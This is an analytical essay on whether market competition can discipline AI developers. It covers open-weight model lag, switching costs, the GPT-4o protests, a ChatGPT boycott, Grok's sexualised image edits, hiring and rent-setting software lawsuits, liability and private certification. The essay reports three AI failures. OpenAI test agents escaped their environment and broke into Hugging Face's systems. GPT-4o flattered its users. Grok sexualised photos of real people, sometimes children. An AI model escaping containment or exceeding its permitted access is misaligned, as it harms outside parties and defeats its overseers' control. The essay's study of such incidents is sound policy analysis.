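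Goldstein and Salib's prediction about fast-following held up well in 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

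| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a new task.

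A user who leaves a leading model for an open one therefore gives up two to ten months of progress. This matters little for drafting letters or summarising complaints. It matters more for the hardest tasks AI can do, where Mozilla found closed models well ahead in expert knowledge work and in finding facts scattered through very long documents.

Many businesses have already switched AI providers. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many different models. Google had led for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text there had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers want to switch easily, so these figures overstate how readily other users switch.

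The Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China investigated US companies' use of Chinese open-weight AI and regard it as a danger. Their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) covers Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses.

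Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures greatly understate how much competition the leading American developers face.

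However, users who leave American developers this way depend on decisions by Chinese ones. Airbnb can keep using the copies it has but has no right to the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

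The chairmen also claim that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to answers collected from American models through fake accounts. If they are right, fast-following is cheap partly because followers can learn from the leader's product. The leaders have strong reasons to stop this, and the gap might widen if they succeeded. Goldstein and Salib's argument would still partly hold because it relies on falling training costs, but followers might take longer to catch up.

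### Chips, cloud computing and the cost of staying in front

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. They accept that these markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models, and do not predict how they will develop. Their conclusion is compatible with much of what Narechania and Sitaraman fear, since a dozen developers could compete fiercely while all renting computers from the same three firms. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) makes this point about Europe, where customers may choose among several models that depend on one cloud provider or one chipmaker.

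Computing power was still heavily concentrated in late 2026, at least by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These figures are not broken down by firm, but data on training runs give some indication of which firms have the most. In Epoch AI's database, as presented by Our World in Data, the seven models with the largest known training runs all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. The size of the training run is missing for about half of the notable models, including many of the newest.

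Costs for the leading AI firms have also grown since Goldstein and Salib made their calculation. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI. The increase makes it harder for a new firm to take the lead, but it does not prove that AI is becoming a natural monopoly, because some of the money pays for answering customers' questions, which is not a fixed cost.

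The AI chip market is more competitive than it was in 2024. Google designs its own AI chips, and Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter. But Google is also a cloud provider and a leading AI developer, so if its chips succeed, it would gain some of the power Nvidia loses.

Narechania and Sitaraman want rules set in advance because competition cases take years. For example, cloud providers would have to treat all developers equally, and services would have to work with one another. They would also add publicly run computing services and user-owned cooperatives. Goldstein and Salib, by contrast, recommend doing nothing for now. They argue that temporary market power rewards firms for inventing better models, and that a regulator who set prices and quality would have to guess where the technology is going.

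Goldstein and Salib's advice makes sense for prices and general ability, where competition is working. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost developers an eighth as much per word of input as o3, the weaker model it replaced. But doing nothing would not solve the problem of hidden steering, and rules on equal access to cloud computing would help only by allowing more rivals to survive.

### What people lose when they switch

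Goldstein and Salib also argue that one firm is unlikely to take the whole market because chatbots differ. Some people, for example, find Claude's manner less frustrating than ChatGPT's and will pay for it even if ChatGPT is better at mathematics. This is a good reason to doubt that a single monopolist will emerge, but people who care about one model's manner cannot get it elsewhere, which gives its developer more power over them.

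Switching becomes harder as an assistant learns about its user. Suppose a woman's assistant knows her children's allergies and her dispute with her landlord, and can use her email, calendar and bank account. To change assistants, she has to explain all this again, connect each account and watch the new assistant closely until she trusts it. If a rival is worth *b* dollars a month more to her, she expects that advantage to last *T* months, and the move costs her *S* dollars in time and trouble, switching pays only if

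*b* × *T* > *S*

If a rival AI is worth $5 a month more to a user and switching takes six hours, which she values at $20 each, the move is worthwhile only if the advantage lasts more than two years. Developers overtake each other every few months, so she may sensibly stay. If the rival could import her history and cut the job to half an hour, the move would pay for itself in two months. Rapid progress gives users more rivals to choose from but less reason to switch, unless switching is easy. When switching is harder, fewer users also leave after a harmful change, which weakens the deterrent described in the previous section.

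Connected accounts add a further difficulty because an assistant can do only what the connected services allow. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compare this with the history of ad blockers. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of how extensions (add-on programs) work in its Chrome browser. The redesign still allowed blockers but limited how many filtering rules they could use and how flexibly they could apply them. Google, which sells more advertising than any other company, said the change improved security and speed. Firefox kept the older design, so people who wanted the full version of a popular blocker had to change browsers.

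Most AI agents now connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that Anthropic released in late 2024 and later gave to an industry foundation. The standard should make switching easier, since a new assistant can use the same connections as the old one. But Gamba and colleagues point out that technology companies fill the foundation's governing board, while organisations representing users have no formal standing. If the board bars all agents from doing something, users will not be able to avoid the restriction by switching assistants. The standard is still young, and outsiders could still persuade the board to include them.

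Organisations have the same problems on a larger scale. Marciniak writes that a firm may have adapted its data, working routines, security procedures and staff skills to one supplier. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months, even though it owed the developer nothing and had many other models to choose from.

Running an open model also takes skill. When Mozilla surveyed about 1,400 software developers on the obstacles, 27% named the cost of computing, 26% security or legal compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Firms with spare engineers can overcome most of these obstacles, but a small charity that depends on one assistant may not be able to. The charity also has less bargaining power when the assistant's developer changes something.

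### How GPT-4o came back, and then went

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it remained ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many people liked its warm, chatty manner. It was sometimes too agreeable, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter its users.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested on social media under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, although no regulator had asked it to. The company later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to switch and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. This acknowledgement is good evidence that the protest changed OpenAI's decision.

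In September, after OpenAI had restored GPT-4o, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service might move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Subscribers who selected GPT-4o could therefore receive answers from a different model in the conversations where they cared most about the difference.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That share was bound to be low because free users could not select the model, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The protest was larger than in August, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

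Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied what the protesters wanted. Wu collected 61,846 public posts on X, excluding replies and reposts, that used the #keep4o hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted them using categories and rules Wu had written. About 93% were clear enough to analyse.

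Of these, 22,879 posts gave a reason for keeping the model. Some gave two, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25.2% |
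| Personal help and a shared working history | 11.4% |

Rivals offered many chatbots that matched or beat GPT-4o on general tests, but in more than a quarter of the posts that gave reasons, users said that nothing equivalent existed. Only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them. This fits the idea that differences between chatbots can tie people to one developer, although people who had happily moved elsewhere had little reason to keep posting.

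Many protesters wanted more than access to GPT-4o. In 46% of the 27,560 posts containing a demand, they asked OpenAI to disclose or explain its decisions, answer users' concerns or take responsibility. In 42%, they asked it to keep or restore GPT-4o. About 20% of these posts included a demand for users to have more control over which model they used, and only 1% included a demand for compensation.

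These percentages describe a small and committed group. The accounts averaged almost ten posts each, and there was about one account for every 140,000 ChatGPT users in early 2026. Wu warns that the posts cannot represent everyone who used GPT-4o, and that the reasons people gave publicly may differ from their real motives.

The sorting is also uncertain. Wu tested it by comparing how five AI models and one person sorted 200 posts. For the six main reasons, agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is fairly good, but Wu has not yet run the same tests on the demands. It is therefore plausible that many protesters wanted accountability, but the exact share could change.

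OpenAI restored access to an existing model, which was the easiest demand to grant because it took a few days and committed the company to very little. After the first protest, Altman promised users plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o, and they got 15 days. That was better than in August, but users had no say in how much notice was "plenty" and nobody to appeal to when they thought it too short.

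### The boycott of ChatGPT

A second protest, a campaign called QuitGPT, urged people in early 2026 to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers objected to a large donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting President Trump, and to the US immigration enforcement agency's use of OpenAI's technology. The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for the military's classified networks just as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic.

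The measurement firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. These are signs of anger, but deleting an app does not cancel a subscription, and many people download a second chatbot without giving up the first. The organisers claimed that far more people had joined, but outsiders could not check how many of them had paid for ChatGPT or stopped using it.

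On 2 March, Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal and said the company would amend the contract to rule out intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. No regulator or court had ordered the change. Users' departures came before it and probably contributed to it, but so did criticism from OpenAI's employees and from experts who had read the published terms. OpenAI kept the contract and did not answer the campaign's original complaints about Brockman's donation and immigration enforcement.

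The boycott also did not stop ChatGPT from growing. It had more than 900 million users in late February and 1.2 billion weekly users by September. Comscore's estimates suggest that ChatGPT's share of Americans' chatbot use fell during the first half of the year, but Google was gaining users for many other reasons, and it is unknown how much the boycott contributed to the fall.

The boycott is still some of the best evidence for the market view. Users could switch to an alternative within minutes, and OpenAI revised its contract with the military within days. However, the conditions were unusually favourable. OpenAI had announced the deal publicly, a well-known rival had just refused similar terms, and newspapers were covering both companies every day. Protesters would have none of these advantages if OpenAI secretly changed how ChatGPT ranks loans.

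### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, people on X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or almost naked. Grok often complied, sometimes even when the pictures were of children, and posted the results publicly. Women whose pictures had been altered complained, and campaigners asked for the feature to be switched off. But the people making the images were also users, and the feature gave them what they wanted.

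Governments became involved within days. In the first week of January, India's government demanded that X deal with the images, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, urgently contacted the company. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. The next day X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images with Grok in public replies. This reduced the number of images, but anyone willing to pay could still make them, and the British government called the change insulting to victims.

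Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. On 14 January California's attorney general also announced an investigation. The same day X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and would block users from creating such images in places where they were illegal.

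Public anger and official pressure grew at the same time, so the dates alone cannot prove which one led X to act. The second change suggests that official pressure mattered, because X tied part of the restriction to local law, and a firm responding only to its customers would have little reason to vary its rules by country. X also took this stronger step only after two countries had blocked the service and a regulator able to impose large fines had opened a case.

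Leaving X would have been a poor remedy. A woman who closed her account in protest could not have stopped someone else from giving Grok her photograph, and she would have been less likely to find out. Users who enjoyed the feature had no reason to leave, and some may have subscribed to keep it.

### When users want something that others think is harmful

OpenAI faced a similar conflict over GPT-4o, although the product's defenders were far more sympathetic. Many protesters said the model had comforted them or helped them through hard times. By November 2025, several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. A member of its technical staff wrote publicly that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

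OpenAI gave in to its users in August and, if the critics were right, kept a harmful product in service for another six months. If the protesters were right, its decision in February took something valuable from people who had no equivalent. Both groups could be right about different people, since a model that comforts one lonely user may encourage another's delusions.

Even the company's compromise, moving emotional conversations to another model, divided people along these lines. It was a safety measure and may have protected some vulnerable users, but in Wu's study about 21% of the posts containing demands included objections to this or other changes in the model's behaviour. A firm that judged success by complaints would have reversed the measure.

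The number of protesters is therefore a poor guide to what a developer should do. People who love a product have a strong reason to organise, while those it has harmed may be ill, dead or unaware of one another. A court can hear evidence from a bereaved family, and a regulator can ask doctors how often such harm occurs and order changes that users dislike. A court or regulator might still have decided to keep GPT-4o, perhaps with warnings or for adults only, or to give its users six months to switch. OpenAI could have consulted families and doctors voluntarily, but it would still have been judging its own product while at risk of losing subscriptions if it withdrew the model and of being sued if it kept it.

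## People who are not the customers, and harms no buyer can refuse alone

Customers punish a firm for harming them much more often than for harming other people. Even if dozens of developers sold equally good models and customers could switch in seconds, their choices would do little to protect a job applicant ranked by an employer's software, or a company hacked by another firm's AI system. Choice can also fail customers themselves when each would gladly give up a product, but only if everyone else did too.

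### Job applicants and the employer's software

An employer buys hiring software to find enough good people quickly. It sees how its recruits turn out but seldom learns how well the rejected applicants would have done. If 1,000 of the retail chain's 4,000 applicants are suitable for its 50 jobs, and the software wrongly discards 200 of them, the chain still has 800 suitable people to choose from. Competition between vendors will make the ranking faster and cheaper, but buyers lose little from the 200 mistakes.

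The leading American lawsuit on the subject is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software to employers, including a feature that compares a résumé with a job posting. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, in some cases within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The judge dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. She allowed the claim of disparate impact, which concerns practices that look neutral but harm a protected group more than others.

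In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over join together in an age-discrimination claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), Mobley met a "low bar" by alleging a single policy of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that this is only the first of two steps. After the plaintiffs gather evidence, the defendant usually asks the court to break up the group, and the court then looks much harder at whether the claims belong together.

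The plaintiffs have since widened the case. HR Dive (2026) reported that in March 2026 they filed an amended complaint alleging that the tools considered employment gaps and medical leave, which could count against disabled people. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported in June that the judge had refused to dismiss claims against the company. In September the plaintiffs asked for a class action covering race, sex, age and disability.

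According to the blog Bot Mutiny's account of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed the class action on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", arguing that each employer switches the features on, configures them and decides whom to reject. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

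Mobley's rejections are weak evidence by themselves. Employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one offer for every 13 applications. If someone had that average chance every time, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be

(1 − 27/356)^100 ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,700. For someone with a quarter of the average chance, it would be about 1 in 7. With so many applicants, a fair system would also produce many people with 100 rejections. A court needs to compare what happens to different groups, and the data that Workday handed over contain no ages. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age at all and gave no opinion on causation.

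Workday also argues that "there is no evidence" that its AI scored the great majority of the people who joined the age claim. It adds that applicants report the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair point against the plaintiffs, since the feature cannot have rejected people at companies that did not use it. But applicants cannot find out whether an employer used it.

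The American Civil Liberties Union met the same difficulty in 2018, when it accused Facebook of letting employers show advertisements for roofing and driving jobs only to men. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) quotes one of the organisation's civil-rights lawyers on why plaintiffs were hard to find: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

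### When many employers use the same model

When one employer wrongly rejects an applicant, she misses out on one job. If other employers use different methods, one of them will probably judge her correctly. That becomes less likely when they all use the same model.

Suppose 100,000 suitable people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer's screening wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If the employers' errors are independent, all five reject the same person with probability 0.1⁵, or one person in 100,000 on average. If the employers share a model and set it up the same way, all five reject the same 10,000 people. Each employer's error rate is 10% either way, so none has a reason to switch from the shared model.

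Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this effect as a ratio:

share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

The ratio is 1 when errors are independent and 10,000 in the example with a shared model. Real cases will lie between the two. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often.

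The same research group then studied commercial systems in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), comparing competing companies' products on 11 collections of text, images and speech. On some inputs, every product failed. When a company improved its product, most of the gains came on inputs that a rival already handled correctly, and improvements rarely reduced the number of inputs that every product got wrong. The study shows that competing systems share failures, but it does not measure how often this happens in hiring, because the products did other jobs, such as recognising spoken commands.

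Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public sets of test results and a résumé-screening task. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Employers who buy from rival developers may therefore still reject many of the same applicants, and competition to build the most accurate model could make this worse.

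Applicants can also benefit when employers share a model. The number of vacancies stays the same, so the model changes only who fills them. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, a mathematical analysis, Peng and Garg (2024) found that more applicants get their first choice when all employers use one algorithm, because the people it favours receive many offers and take the one they like best. People who can send only a few applications are also at less of a disadvantage against those who send hundreds. Applicants whom the algorithm underrates lose out, because no employer uses a different algorithm that might rate them higher.

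Nobody knows how much of this happens among Workday's customers. The company says two different firms built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and customers can configure the features differently. This suggests less overlap than in the example of five identical employers. An outside researcher could measure the overlap only with records from many employers, which no single employer holds.

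### Tenants and rent-setting software

RealPage sold landlords software that recommended what rent to charge. American tenants alleged that landlords and RealPage used it to conspire to raise rents. According to the tenants, landlords supplied confidential information about their flats, which the software used to advise competing landlords.

A landlord who sets the rent too high on her own ends up with empty flats. She runs less risk if nearby landlords raise their rents too, as they might if they follow recommendations from the same program. Stronger competition among software companies would not protect tenants from these higher rents, since landlords would prefer whichever program earned them the most. Moving may not help a tenant either, because the same program may have set the rent on her next flat.

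Each tenant usually loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Someone who overpays by $25 a month loses $300 a year, but a million such tenants together lose $300 million. American law deals with this through class actions, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved the tenants' settlement, although one legal expert warned that it was not necessarily the last word on pricing by algorithm.

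The settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists the fund at $359,925,000. The fund covers people who rented directly from landlords at properties licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies also agreed to change their business practices, but they deny wrongdoing. The court did not decide who was right, so it never established how much extra rent, if any, the companies collected. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether $360 million will deter anyone.

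Governments also brought cases, so tenants had public prosecutors as well as private lawyers on their side. The prosecutors did not need a tenant to discover the problem first. Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reports that Willow Bridge, a property manager in Dallas, settled with the Justice Department in a federal lawsuit in North Carolina. The District of Columbia reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two landlords, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

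### An outsider's loss: the Hugging Face incident

Applicants and tenants at least deal with the firm that bought the software, but AI systems also harm people who have no dealings with the developer, the deployer or any customer.

During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, the company's AI agents got out of the testing environment and entered, without permission, the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 700 agents took part, according to the lawsuit described in ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI has called the incident serious and says it has taken a series of actions in response.

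Hugging Face could not have avoided this incident by declining to buy OpenAI's products. OpenAI's own customers lost nothing, so they had little reason to leave. The formula for when losing customers deters a firm also leaves out outsiders' losses. The incident happened during a test, so public oversight that began only at a model's release would have come too late.

On 29 September, the non-profit law group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that it broke the state's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's complaint that OpenAI insists on "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", meaning that it leaves others to bear them. LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI from entering other people's computers without authorisation,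 including through its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI and that LASST seeks no damages. LASST must therefore show that the incident harmed LASST itself, and it says it had to divert staff and money to respond. It also alleges that OpenAI's staff knew about the unauthorised access or wilfully ignored it, which may be hard to prove because the access happened during a test that went wrong.

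A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The law does not make developers automatically liable, so LASST still has to prove the rest of its case.

### Products that people would give up only together

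Buyers can also be stuck with a product they would rather nobody used. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this on American university students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They also asked how much students would want, or would pay, to have others at their university deactivate along with them. Real money depended on the answers, so students had a reason to be honest.

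On average, a student wanted $59 to leave TikTok alone and $47 to leave Instagram alone. But the average user would have paid $28 for everyone, herself included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Setting the existing situation at zero, these are the values for an average user:

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps using it | $0 | $0 |
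| She leaves alone | −$59 | −$47 |
| Everyone leaves | +$28 | +$10 |

Students valued their own access to TikTok at $59 a month, but much of that value comes from not being left out. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. A rival app would not help these students much, since they would have to join it as soon as their friends did.

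The result does not carry over directly to AI. A chatbot that explains a tax form is just as useful to someone whose friends have never heard of it. The students were also young, lived among other users and gave up their accounts for only a month, and they might have valued a permanent change differently.

The trap is more plausible where people use AI to compete with each other. Suppose 13 equally good applicants want one job. One pays $20 for an AI system that polishes her application, and her chances rise. The others then do the same, so each again has a 1 in 13 chance and is $20 poorer. Anyone who stops alone falls behind. The employer, facing 13 equally polished letters, may buy software to rank them. Students whose marks depend on beating their classmates could be in the same position.

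Even here, part of the benefit is real, since an applicant who writes poorly in English may get her first fair hearing because AI polished her application. Finding out how many people would pay for everyone to stop using AI tools would take an experiment like the one Bursztyn and colleagues ran on TikTok. Polls in which people say that AI is moving too fast while they go on using it are consistent with a trap, but respondents have no money at stake.

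People sometimes escape such traps without the state. Some American parents have signed a pledge called Wait Until 8th, promising not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect once ten families in a child's grade have signed, so nobody has to go first. This works for parents who can find each other through the school, but it would be much harder for 13 applicants who are strangers and rivals. The employer could help by replacing the letters with a supervised test.

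### How far lawsuits can make firms pay

Defenders of the market rely mainly on liability to protect people who are not customers. A firm that must pay for the damage it does has a reason to prevent it. Unlike a rule written in advance, liability does not require an official to predict what will go wrong. It may even serve outsiders better than customers in one respect, because outsiders have not signed terms of service that limit their right to sue.

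How well it works depends on how much of the harm the firm expects to pay for. If a product does *H* dollars of harm and victims have a chance *q* of noticing it, proving the cause and collecting the money, the firm expects to pay

*q* × *H*

A careful society would spend up to *H*, the cost of the harm, to prevent it, but a firm that considers only its own costs will spend no more than *q* × *H*, where *q* is the chance that it has to pay for the harm. If *H* is $100 million and *q* is 1 in 10, the firm expects to pay $10 million, so it will refuse to spend $30 million on a precaution that would prevent all of the harm.

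When harm is thinly spread, *q* is low because few people will sue over $300. Class actions raise *q*, as the RealPage settlement did, but only if the victims have enough in common. Workday argues against a class because each employer configured the features and decided whom to reject for itself. If the court agrees, each applicant may have to prove her own case against a company with far more lawyers.

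Harm that is hard to trace is a worse problem. A court could multiply damages to make up for cases nobody brings. If only 1 in 10 victims can prove harm, awarding those victims ten times their loss would restore the firm's incentive to be careful. But the judge would have to know how many cases had gone undetected. It might be simpler to require employers to keep the scores that software gives applicants and to tell applicants they were scored, which would raise *q* directly.

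Lawsuits deal least well with harm larger than the firm could pay for. If a firm worth $50 billion has a system with a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage, the expected harm is $5 billion. But the firm can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what the danger would justify.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system does modest damage in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, he would let courts award punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened. The developer would then pay for the danger while it still had the money. A court could consider such an award in a case like Hugging Face's, though LASST has not asked for one. Weil's method requires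 courts to be able to estimate how bad a worse accident would have been, and it depends on smaller accidents happening before a catastrophe, which they may not.

### Insurance and contracts

Insurance can make up for some of these weaknesses. If a developer must carry insurance, the policy can cover damages that exceed the developer's own assets. The insurer also has a reason to inspect the developer's safety practices and to charge careless firms more, as car insurers do with dangerous drivers. An insurer might likewise raise an employer's premium for using a hiring tool with a bad record.

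Insurers set their prices from claims. If job applicants never discover that a hiring model rejected them unfairly, they make no claims, and the model looks safe. Insurers also depend on most of their customers not having losses at the same time, but a model used by thousands of companies can fail in all of them at once, so an insurer may face thousands of simultaneous claims. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had sought permission from American regulators to exclude AI risks from some policies.

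Nuclear power is a useful precedent for very large risks. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. The act also caps their total liability. Private insurers provide the initial coverage, but Congress made it compulsory and decided who bears the losses above the cap.

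Contracts help when the people involved can find each other beforehand. A retail chain can require its software vendor to test for bias and to pay any damages if the chain loses a discrimination case. This gives the vendor a good reason to be careful, which benefits job applicants even though they signed nothing. But that incentive is only as strong as discrimination law, because if applicants cannot sue the chain, it has no damages to pass on to the vendor. Contracts help even less with an accident like the one at Hugging Face, because every organisation with a computer would have to negotiate with every AI developer before either knew they had a reason to.

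### Dean Ball's proposal for competing certifiers

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, has proposed the most developed private alternative to a government regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise several private bodies to oversee the developers of the most capable systems. A developer could choose to join one. The body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care, and in return the developer would gain protection from lawsuits over what its users did with its models.

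Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. Developers change their models almost weekly, and legal definitions of a dangerous model go out of date just as fast. He therefore wants the private bodies to examine the whole firm, including models it uses only in-house. These bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, so developers would leave a body with a clumsy method for a better one. They could also help developers share safety research, which competition law might stop developers from doing directly.

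This plan would have dealt with the Hugging Face incident better than customer choice does. Months before anyone outside the company was harmed, a certifier that examined in-house work could have asked how OpenAI isolated its tests. Ball's protection from lawsuits also covers only misuse by users. No user misused anything in that test, so OpenAI could still be sued over it.

Certification is also the private remedy best suited to harms too large to compensate, because it tries to prevent them. But developers join voluntarily, so a reckless firm could stay uncertified and remain fully liable. Liability deters a firm least when the damage would exceed its assets. Ball expects the leading firms' practices to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry, and a court might treat the certified standard as what any careful developer should do.

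The plan would take away some outsiders' right to compensation. In a hypothetical case, fraudsters use a developer's model to rob 1,000 pensioners a year, and 50 of the victims recover their money by suing the developer. Certification improves monitoring and reduces the number of victims to 600, but none of them can sue the developer. The public is better off overall because there are 400 fewer robberies, but it would be worse off if monitoring prevented only 20. Pensioners therefore have a large interest in how strict the standard is, but the certifier's customer is the developer.

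Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage investments they created, and many top-rated investments collapsed. Ball recognises the risk of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. Government would also authorise and oversee the certifiers, but it would need staff who could tell a strict certifier from a lenient one, which brings back some of the problems Ball hoped to avoid.

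The proposal changes nothing for job applicants at first, because Ball leaves civil-rights and consumer law as they are. He says lawmakers could later extend the scheme to cover bias, provided that certified firms also gained protection from civil-rights claims. A certifier could test a hiring model on thousands of invented résumés and find unfairness that no single applicant could detect. But if the certifier missed some unfairness, people like Mobley might have no case against the vendor.

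### The public law behind private remedies

Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that because legislators were reluctant to act, firms should do more to check their own systems by adopting codes of conduct and publishing statements of how the systems affect people. She also argued for more protection for whistleblowers. Publicity alone sometimes works. In 2016 reporters revealed that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity", and three months later the company removed these categories for housing, credit and job advertisements. But in 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a legal charge over Facebook job advertisements aimed only at men.

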